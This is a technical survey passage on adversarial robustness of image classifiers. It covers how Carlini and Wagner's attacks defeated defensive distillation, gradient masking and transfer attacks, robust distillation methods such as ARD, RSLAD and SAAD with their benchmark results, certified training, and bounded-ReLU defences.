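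- The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target must then pull ahead before $f$ stops falling. With $\kappa=0$ the attack stops at the boundary between classes, and with $\kappa=40$ it continues until the target leads by 40.
- The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. If it is too small, the image stays as it was. If it is too large, the search rushes to the target class and changes more than necessary. The attacker finds a good value by binary search.
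- The variable $w$ keeps the image valid. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of $x'$ lies between 0 and 1, whatever values the optimiser gives $w$.

The attacker runs gradient descent from several random starting points near the image, keeps the successful result closest to the original, and rounds its pixels to the whole-number brightness levels that an image file can store.

Because $f$ is computed from the logits, it avoids the saturated softmax. The attacker also does not need to know $T$. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, $f$ grows by the same factor, and making $c$ 100 times smaller cancels the increase.

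The choice of $f$ matters even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on an ordinary MNIST network. The version based on gaps between logits reached a randomly chosen target every time, while an otherwise identical version based on gaps between probabilities did so 44% of the time.

For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, the attacker restores the pixel that contributed least and keeps it fixed, until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. For L-infinity, the attacker replaces the L2 term with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

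All three attacks succeeded on every image. On the ordinary MNIST network, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to estimate the smallest change that would fool a network. These figures suggest that JSMA overestimates that change by a factor of about three, even when it works.

### How much robustness distillation added

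Carlini and Wagner then trained distilled networks at $T=100$, with the same architectures that Papernot and colleagues had used, and attacked them. The success rate was again 100% for all three distances on both datasets. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen target class:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
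|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". This is fair for L0, the distance that Papernot and colleagues mainly used to argue for the defence. Papernot's group had estimated that distillation increased robustness by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10, but under the better attack the gains are 19% and 15%.

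The CIFAR-10 figures for the other two distances are harder to dismiss. The average L2 distance rose by 82% and the average L-infinity distance by 77%, although Carlini and Wagner describe their L-infinity attack as performing about equally well on both kinds of network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also found an increase in an independent test using the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. It needs no gradients, logits or probabilities, so a saturated softmax cannot affect it. When the results are converted to L2 distance, the typical adversarial example was about 8% further from the original on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, and about 52% further on CIFAR-10.

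So distillation probably did make the CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust, possibly because this network overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones. Papernot and colleagues had expected soft labels to reduce overfitting.

The gain was still too small to make the network secure. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than 3 of the 255 brightness levels, and Carlini and Wagner could not see the difference in their examples. The average L-infinity change of 0.023 is also below the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031, even though the attacker had to reach a particular wrong class rather than any wrong class. At that limit, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy against an untargeted white-box attack. "Almost no value" is therefore a reasonable verdict on distillation as a security measure,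 but it understates how much distillation increased the distances on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether a higher temperature helps. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them first with JSMA, which succeeded far less often as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. With their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial image was −0.05, or practically none. On MNIST, raising the temperature had only made JSMA fail more often. They did not report the same experiment for CIFAR-10, where distillation made more difference, so the temperature may have had some effect there.

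Later attacks confirmed that distilled networks were easy to fool. The elastic-net attack in *EAD* (2017) extends Carlini and Wagner's objective with a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. It also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every distillation temperature tested. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, reached a 100% success rate with a faster white-box attack.

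### Adversarial images from undefended networks

An attacker can also avoid using the student's gradients. Papernot and several co-authors showed this themselves in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker sees only the labels that the target network assigns. The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as 100 digits, gets the target's labels for them and trains a substitute network on the labelled images. The attacker then makes a new image from each existing one by changing it in the direction to which the substitute's output is most sensitive, gets the target's labels for the new images, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the number of images, so six rounds starting from 100 digits take 6,400 queries.

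They tried this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but the images it made using the substitute fooled those networks at all three temperatures. They suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training images, while the substitute, which is not distilled, keeps the gradients that FGSM needs.

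This comparison is a useful general test for gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker and should do at least as well, so if the transfer attack does better, the target's gradients are probably misleading. In the same experiments, a network trained on FGSM images with changes of 0.15 misclassified 10% of images when attacked directly with changes of 0.3, but 39% when the images came from a substitute, because its training had partly hidden the gradients. A network trained with changes of 0.3 misclassified 0.9% under the direct attack and 1.3% under the transfer attack, so its training had given real protection against changes of that size.

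Carlini and Wagner found that the confidence parameter $\kappa$ controls how well their images transfer. An image that only just crosses one network's boundary may fall on the correct side of another's, so images that the first network misclassifies by a wide margin are more likely to fool both. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, nearly all the images transferred at $\kappa=20$, but they needed $\kappa=40$ to transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one. Distillation therefore made transfer harder but did not stop it, and the attacker had to change the images more to reach the higher confidence. *EAD* reports a lower success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack in this setting, nearly 88% at best, but its own attack reached nearly 99% at $\kappa=50$.

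By November 2016, Papernot and other co-authors had concluded in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) that defences are open to transfer attacks if they interfere with how attackers search for adversarial examples but leave the network's underlying errors in place.

### The FGSM result that nobody explained

A few days after Carlini and Wagner's first attack appeared in July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, which gave new results supporting the defence. They ran FGSM on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a student trained at $T=100$. Their short report does not discuss Carlini and Wagner's modified JSMA.

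Vanishing gradients could easily produce this result. If every component of the gradient rounds to zero, FGSM returns the original image, and the attack's apparent success rate equals the network's ordinary error rate. Carlini and Wagner's distilled MNIST network misclassified 0.9% of unaltered digits, which is not far below 1.5%.

However, Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remains effective against FGSM even after the attacker divides the logits by $T$, and they write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". Rounding cannot be the cause, because the division returns the logits to a normal size. The substitute experiments show that single-step changes can fool distilled networks, so the adversarial images exist, but FGSM fails to find them from the student's own gradient. The gradient at the original image may poorly predict the effect of a step as large as 0.3, which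 would resemble catastrophic overfitting. Neither pair of researchers tested this explanation.

### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence by transfer and by optimisation, and proposed a version meant to resist both. It keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the saturation, and passes on the teacher's uncertainty instead of its softened probabilities. The student also has an extra outlier class for suspicious images.

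The teacher trains on hard labels as usual. To measure its uncertainty about a training image, the defender runs the image through it $N$ times with dropout switched on. Dropout temporarily removes randomly chosen units from the network, so each pass gives slightly different logits. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ is the variance of the logits over the passes, added up over the classes:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\big(z_j^{m}(x)-\bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

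Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit of class $j$ on pass $m$ and $\bar z_j(x)$ is its average. To get the outlier class's share of the new label, the defender divides $\sigma(x)$ by its largest value over the training images and multiplies by a weight $\alpha$. The correct class receives the rest, and all other classes receive zero.

With their setting of $\alpha=0.9$, an image with a third of the maximum variance gets a label of 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the student learns to treat it as an outlier. These labels contain no information about which digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues had once considered that information the main advantage of a teacher over hand-written soft labels.

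The student's loss also includes a small penalty based on the gap between logits, meant to help against very small changes. The formula as printed has no effect on correctly classified images, so it probably contains a sign error. The penalty seems intended to widen the correct class's lead.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision only on MNIST, with 20 dropout passes. The student classified 97.28% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network with the same architecture and number of training epochs. It assigned fewer than 1% of unaltered digits to the outlier class.

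The tests used three white-box attacks: a version of FGSM, JSMA, and an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's. Against the undefended network, these succeeded on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images, respectively. The revised defence counts as successful when the student either gives the right digit or reports an outlier. By this measure, it succeeded on a large share of the FGSM and JSMA images with an L2 change below 4. Changes above 5 began to affect the digit itself, for example by erasing part of it. The optimisation attack still succeeded when its confidence parameter was between 2 and 2.5.

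Papernot and McDaniel offer better evidence against gradient masking than anyone offered for the original defence. They made adversarial images on surrogate networks, some defended and some not, that had the same architecture and training data as the student, then tested the images on the student. These images succeeded about as often as direct attacks, whereas with masking they would have succeeded more often than direct attacks. But Papernot and McDaniel used standard attacks, and their only adjustment for the outlier class was to keep the attacks from targeting it. They call their evaluation preliminary.

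No published attack appears to have targeted this revision specifically. That is weak evidence in its favour, because few later researchers seem to have tested it and the optimisation attack could still succeed in its own experiments. The measure of uncertainty it depends on is also open to doubt. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) found that dropout makes networks somewhat harder to fool but probably underestimates uncertainty significantly, and does not present dropout as a convincing defence by itself.

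### The same fault in later networks

Very large logits have continued to distort tests of other defences. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network that Matan Atzmon and colleagues had trained with a different method. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and PGD with a limit of 0.031 reduced this only to 78.94%, whatever step size they chose. Nearly every component of the gradient was exactly zero. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had not been misled, since they had reported 43.17%, but anyone who relied on ordinary PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness.

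One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD avoids the problem with a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\frac{z_{\text{rival}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

The rival is the wrong class with the highest logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits across all classes. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Carlini and Wagner's $f$ does change with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough scale could in principle mask its gradient too.

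Rounding can distort gradients well before they reach zero. Once the correct class's logit leads by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that would lower the correct class's logit then disappears, while the part that raises the wrong classes' logits remains, so the attack may follow a distorted direction. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse both kinds of error in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They rescale the logits at every step so that the gap between the two largest takes a fixed value, chosen to minimise the relative error. With two classes, their formula gives a best gap of about 1.28. This rescaling suits distilled networks better than dividing by $T$, because it adjusts to each image and the attacker need not know the temperature. In their experiments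 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting attack was stronger than those using cross-entropy, DLR or Carlini and Wagner's loss.

The rounding problem also casts doubt on Xuan and colleagues' finding that training at a high temperature protects a network against PGD. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer, whose accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 97.87%. They ran every attack at temperature 1 and reasoned that this would keep the gradients at full strength. Carlini and Wagner's measurements imply the opposite, because a network trained at $T=100$ saturates at temperature 1. Xuan and colleagues also observed that PGD hardly changed these networks' logits, as one would expect if the gradients were almost zero.

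Even their ResNet-50's much lower accuracy of 37.32% under the Carlini–Wagner attack probably overstates its robustness, because their version of that attack left an ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced the same network to 0%. Rerunning PGD with the logits divided by 100 would be a simple test of how much of the robustness is real.

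## Students trained to copy a robust teacher

Defensive distillation trained a student to copy an ordinary teacher, which had no robustness to pass on. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) repeated the method on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, using a temperature of 30. The teacher and student, both ResNet-18 networks, each classified about 95% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Goldblum and colleagues then instead took the soft labels from an adversarially trained teacher, which scored 44.46% under the same attack. A student with the same architecture, trained to copy this teacher on unaltered images alone, scored 40.13%.

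That seemed to offer robustness with little computation, since the student never saw an attacked image, but it worked badly with other teachers. One was a large WideResNet trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its attacked copy. This teacher scored 56.61%, and a small MobileNetV2 that copied it scored 21.69%. Results with AutoAttack are even worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports an experiment in which a robust teacher scored 42.48% at a limit of 8/255, and a student that copied it on unaltered images scored 0.52%. To gain the teacher's robustness reliably, the student has to match it on attacked images too.

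### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues called their method for this adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Let $F_T(x)$ and $S_T(x)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign at temperature $T$, and let $L$ be the cross-entropy loss. The trainer adjusts the student to minimise the average over the training images of

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F_T(x)\,\|\,S_T(x+\delta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_T(x),y\big)$$

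$$\text{where}\quad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(S_T(x+\delta'),y\big)$$

- The second line is the inner maximisation. Ten steps of PGD search for the permitted change $\delta$ that most raises the student's loss on the true label $y$. The teacher plays no part in this search.
- The KL divergence compares the teacher's probabilities for the original image with the student's probabilities for the attacked copy. The teacher only ever sees unaltered images, so the trainer can compute its logits in advance.
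- The temperature $T$ shrinks the gradient by a factor of roughly $T^2$, and the $T^2$ in front restores it. Goldblum and colleagues used $T=30$ on CIFAR-10 and $T=5$ on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.
- The last term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 they mostly set $\alpha=1$, which removes it, and on CIFAR-100 they used $\alpha=0.93$.

A MobileNetV2 student trained with the TRADES teacher scored 50.42% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for the same network adversarially trained without a teacher. Raising the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the student's score only to 49.98%. The student had 2.3 million parameters, about 5% of the teacher's 46.2 million. These results predate AutoAttack and are now mainly of historical interest.

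ARD shares little with defensive distillation beyond the soft labels:

| | Defensive distillation | ARD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Ordinary network, trained at a high temperature | Adversarially trained network |
| Student's training images | Unaltered | Attacked afresh as the student learns |
| Size of student | Same as the teacher | Usually much smaller |
| Purpose | Make a network hard to attack without adversarial training | Make a small network more robust than adversarial training alone can |

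The temperature also matters much less. When Goldblum and colleagues trained a student to copy a robust teacher on unaltered images, it scored between 38.2% and 38.7% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100, and 35.4% at $T=1$. In defensive distillation, the student's logits became too large. That should not happen in ARD, because the teacher learns at temperature 1 and a student that matches it at $T=30$ ends up with logits of ordinary size.

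ARD doesn't save computation. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours to train a MobileNetV2 with ARD and the same time to train one adversarially without a teacher, and ARD also requires training the teacher. A faster version, which reuses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network, took about 5 hours but reached only 37.07%.

### Soft labels in every term

ARD still uses the true label in two places, the attack and the loss on unaltered images. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, replaced both with the teacher's probabilities and fixed the temperature at 1. Their method, RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), minimises

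$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the permitted image that maximises $\mathrm{KL}(F(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$. The attack therefore looks for the image on which the student departs furthest from the teacher, which is not necessarily the one on which it gives the true class the lowest probability.

In 2021 a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 51.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.19% for one trained with ARD and 53.08% for its teacher. Some of the difference from ARD came from longer training, since ARD reached 49.70% when Zi and colleagues also ran it for 300 epochs. Changing the attack alone raised that score to 50.35%, and changing the student's loss alone raised it to 49.94%.

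The labels had to come from a robust network. The same procedure gave 42.87% with labels from an ordinary teacher and 47.88% with label smoothing. Under adversarial training, a teacher's information about which classes look alike is useful only if it stays reliable under attack. These results are more direct evidence of what soft labels contribute than the 2015 experiments could offer.

Later methods mostly changed how the student uses the teacher. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several. IAD relies partly on the student's own predictions because the teacher's may be unreliable. MTARD adds a second teacher trained on unaltered images, and AdaAD uses the teacher's predictions for the attacked image rather than for the original. IGDM also makes the student's outputs change in the same way as the teacher's when the image changes.

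*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that mixing true labels into RSLAD raises accuracy on unaltered images, while giving more weight to the teacher's labels raises robustness. It also reports that the student was most robust when the teacher's training stopped partway through.

### When a better teacher gives a worse student

Zi and colleagues had seen a related problem when they moved to larger and more robust teachers. Their ResNet-18 student improved at first and then got worse. They called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to copy.

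In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) tested that explanation with 15 teachers from RobustBench. They distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The table shows six of the teachers, with accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. The numbers in the WideResNet names give depth and width.

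| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Students' average accuracy | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (a) | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (b) | 59.53% | 48.50% | 65% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%. Five of the 15 teachers, including the most robust one, produced students that scored lower than this on average. Teacher size cannot be the main reason. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same architecture, but their students differ by more than six points, and the ResNet-18 teacher did badly although it was no larger than its student.

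The last column gives the share of transferable images, on which Lee and Chung base their alternative explanation. They attack an image against the student and run the teacher on the result. The image counts as transferable if the teacher's output is no closer to its output for the original image than to its output for an image attacked against the teacher itself. When the share is low, the attacks used in the student's training hardly change the teacher's output. The teacher still gives the right class a probability close to 1, so its soft labels are nearly hard labels.

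Students of such teachers suffered from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. With RSLAD, students of the 73.71% and 63.38% teachers ended 5.4 and 7.0 points below their peaks, while students of two good teachers lost at most 0.2. Because these teachers differ in many other ways, an experiment on a single good teacher provides more convincing evidence. As Lee and Chung mixed more of the true label into that teacher's outputs, its students' predictions under attack varied more with the training sample. Students with more variable predictions also tended to overfit more.

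Their remedy, SAAD, gives less weight to images on which the teacher is very confident. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for the attacked image:

$$w=-\sum_i F_i(x')\ln F_i(x')$$

Each image is weighted by the entropy of the teacher's prediction. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three classes, the weight is 1.03. If it assigns 0.999 to one class and 0.001 to another, the weight is 0.008, and the image has almost no influence. Entropy is a substitute for transferability that takes less computation, since measuring transferability would require a separate attack on the teacher. The weights multiply a loss that combines AdaAD and IGDM.

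With the 73.71% teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with SAAD reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for IGDM, the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.58% and 24.81%. Three black-box attacks did less damage than AutoAttack to a SAAD student trained with the 63.38% teacher, so there is no sign of gradient masking. Part of the gain may come from SAAD's averaging of the student's weights over the later epochs, which is known to reduce robust overfitting.

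Choosing a suitable teacher helped at least as much as the weighting. With a less confident teacher that itself scored only 57.71%, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%.

### Images the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung had linked confident teachers to overfitting without fully explaining the link. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026), they propose a mechanism in which a small network cannot learn to classify some training images robustly, and a teacher does harm when it is confident about those images.

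Lee and Chung call a training image robustly unlearnable if all the networks they trained misclassify it when it is attacked. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six training methods and ten random starts for each. They took each network at the point in training when it was most robust and attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 attacked images.

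Whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network and the attack as well as the image. The same procedure found 8,979 unlearnable images for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10. For ResNet-18, the number fell to 38 when the attack was limited to 2/255. A large teacher's confidence about an image can therefore be justified even when its student cannot learn that image.

They prove that this is enough to cause overfitting in a simplified setting with two classes. Each image consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain only random noise. In most images the signal is a feature $u$, and in a few it is a different feature $v$. The student is a two-layer network whose weights cannot respond to $v$. Both teachers are confident about images with $u$, but only one can use $v$. The other gives each class a probability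 of 0.5 on images with $v$.

The gradient of the distillation loss shows why the teachers have different effects. Let $p$ be the probability the student assigns to the correct class on the attacked image, and $q$ the probability the teacher assigns to it on the original. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's output for the correct class is $p-q$.

On an image with $v$, the student initially extracts no useful signal, so $p$ is about 0.5. If the teacher is uncertain, $q$ is also 0.5 and the image has almost no effect on training. If the teacher is confident, $q$ is close to 1 and the derivative is about −0.5. Training then keeps pushing the student towards the correct class, which it can only do by making the student memorise the noise in that image.

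The student learns $u$ with either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, its error under attack on new images containing $u$ approaches zero. With the confident teacher, the student also memorises noise, which the attacker can exploit, and the error is at least about one half. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way once the training data includes a few images with $v$. These results hold with high probability for sufficiently large inputs. The result for the uncertain teacher holds over a training period longer than memorisation takes in the other cases.

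The proof assumes that the student cannot use $v$, so it does not show whether real networks fail for this reason. Lee and Chung therefore varied the share of unlearnable images in CIFAR-10 training sets from 0% to 20%. As the share rose, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on test images fell when it learned without a teacher or from a confident one. With an uncertain teacher, its robust accuracy stayed stable even at 20%.

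They also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran ordinary adversarial training. The network fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on test images followed almost the same course as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. The network had evidently learned little of general use from the unlearnable images even when their labels were correct.

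A third test changed the limit on the attack. If unlearnable images are the cause, the choice of teacher should hardly matter at 2/255, where very few images are unlearnable. Students of the best and worst of four teachers differed by only 2 points at that limit, compared with 13.6 points at 8/255. Together, these tests make a good case for the mechanism on CIFAR-10, though all of them used ResNet-18 students.

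The account also suggests how to choose a teacher. Lee and Chung measured each candidate's average entropy on images that a single reference network had failed to learn. This predicted the student's robustness well (with a correlation above 0.9), and the teacher's own AutoAttack score did not. They then trained students with five distillation methods and two teachers:

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Teacher's accuracy | Students' accuracy, five methods | Average fall from peak |
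|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 66.10% | 38.40% to 43.91% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 57.71% | 48.66% to 52.73% | 0.5 points |

The accuracies are again measured under AutoAttack. Every method did better with the less robust teacher, and the choice of teacher affected accuracy more than the method did. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have closed only about half of the gap under PGD, so a confident teacher seems to reduce the student's robustness somewhat even before overfitting begins.

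### Distillation for provable robustness

All these scores are only upper bounds on robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains a student whose robustness a verifier can prove. Unlike randomized smoothing, AD-CERT adds no noise at prediction time.

AD-CERT combines distillation with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit could take under any permitted change to the image. For example, if a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for every logit. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

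The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation treats every value as free to reach its extreme independently of the others. Training can make them narrower. AD-CERT minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

Here $x'$ is the image altered to attack the student, and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy loss computed from the least favourable logits in the ranges. The first term comes from ARD, with the temperature set to 1. The teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional networks.

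On CIFAR-10 the results were as follows:

| Limit | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros for the teachers are estimates from the first ten images. The verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds, but they may still be robust. For the student at 8/255, the true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, an unusually narrow range. This comes with a loss of almost 20 points in accuracy on unaltered images.

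The teacher contributes little to the certified score. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, combines the same interval loss with ordinary adversarial training on hard labels. It certified 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255, so the teacher's labels added about 0.7 and 0.4 points. SortNet, a specialised architecture that does not use ReLU, certified 40.39% at 8/255 without a teacher.

### What the teacher adds to adversarial training

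Comparisons like this one are relevant to the general objection that adversarial training is the real source of robustness and distillation only transfers it efficiently. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for this view.

The algebra largely supports the first half of this view. For a given attacked image, the gradient of ARD's KL term at temperature 1 with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is $S_i(x')-F_i(x)$. Adversarial training has the same gradient, except that the teacher's probability $F_i(x)$ is replaced by 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. ARD is therefore adversarial training with different labels, and the teacher's contribution depends on how much better its labels are.

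Goldblum and colleagues' experiments allow the two ingredients to be separated. In each case the student is a MobileNetV2, any teacher is a ResNet-18, and the score is accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Teacher | Student trained on unaltered images | Student trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 44.61% |
| Adversarially trained | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| None | not reported | 46.90% |

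Training on attacked images gives the student most of its robustness, even without a teacher. Copying a robust teacher as well adds about three points, while copying an ordinary one removes about two. The 38.21% result is unreliable evidence that a robust teacher can replace attacked images, because copying on unaltered images failed completely under AutoAttack.

The second half of the objection, that distillation only transfers robustness, fits the evidence less well. In this table, a ResNet-18 student scored 51.21% after copying an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture, which scored 44.46%. Transfer alone cannot make a student more robust than its teacher, so the soft labels must also help in some other way.

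One likely benefit of soft labels is that they limit how confident the student becomes, whereas training on hard labels keeps pushing the logits further apart. If a teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the student's loss is lowest when their logits differ by $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, so training does not widen the gap beyond that. This agrees with Lee and Chung's finding that uncertain labels protect against overfitting.

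Recent AutoAttack results put the overall benefit at a few points. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, combined soft labels for original and attacked images with a modified PGD attack. The table sets their results beside others for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Experiment | PGD training, no teacher | TRADES, no teacher | ARD | Best distillation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | 45.83% | 49.23% | 49.19% | 51.49% (RSLAD) |
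| Zou and colleagues | 46.63% | not tested | 45.78% | 47.75% (DARD) |
| Lee and Chung, 73.71% teacher | 40.85% | 46.46% | 41.66% | 50.34% (SAAD) |
| Lee and Chung, 57.71% teacher | 40.85% | 46.46% | 48.78% | 52.69% (SAAD) |

ARD does not reliably beat training without a teacher. The best method in each row beats the stronger teacher-free alternative by one to six points, but the largest gains are partly due to weak baselines. Lee and Chung's PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored about five points lower than the other two groups' models, probably because they measured it after robust overfitting had set in. Even the best distilled students are only about two points ahead of the 50.45% that a ResNet-18 reached with a fast form of adversarial training.

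Further refinements to distillation have added little robustness. Takahashi and colleagues started with a method that also matches the teacher's internal features, and added a second teacher trained on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.25% to about 84%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed close to 51.8%.

The student's size made far more difference. With the original method and a 46-million-parameter teacher, students with 1, 5, 11 and 21 million parameters scored 44.29%, 48.82%, 51.78% and 53.52% under AutoAttack. Distillation was meant to help the smallest networks most, but they are still much easier to fool than the larger ones.

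## Bounded ReLU with Gaussian noise in the training images

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (July 2017), Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat of IBM Research Ireland proposed capping the output of every ReLU at a maximum value and training the network on copies of the images with random noise added. Unlike distillation, which changes the labels that a network learns from, this defence keeps the ordinary hard labels. The defender does not need to make adversarial examples, train a teacher or know which attack to expect.

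They reported that this combination beat the other defences they tried, and that attackers would have to change an image enough for people to notice. Four months later, Carlini and Wagner defeated it without modifying their existing attack. They found that the noise made a network slightly harder to fool and that the cap barely helped.

### Capping the activation function

The capped function, bounded ReLU (BReLU), is older than the defence. Shan Sung Liew and colleagues proposed it in 2016 to make training more stable, and *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, still gives that as its purpose: ReLU's outputs have no upper limit, which can destabilise training. For a cap $t$, the function is

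$$f_t(z)=\begin{cases}0, & z<0\\ z, & 0\le z<t\\ t, & z\ge t\end{cases}$$

Zantedeschi and colleagues advise choosing the cap $t$ to suit the range of the inputs, and they used $t=1$ for pixels between 0 and 1. If $t$ is too low, the network cannot pass on enough information to classify images. If it is too high, the function behaves like ReLU.

Their case for the cap is that errors build up from layer to layer. A small change to the image alters the values in the first layer, these alter the values in the second, and the errors may grow until the wrong class wins. A cap should limit that growth. Suppose $t=1$ and an attack shifts the input of a unit by 0.1. The effect on the unit's output depends on where the input started:

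| Input before the attack | ReLU, input raised by 0.1 | BReLU, input raised by 0.1 | BReLU, input lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | +0.1 | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| 1.4 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

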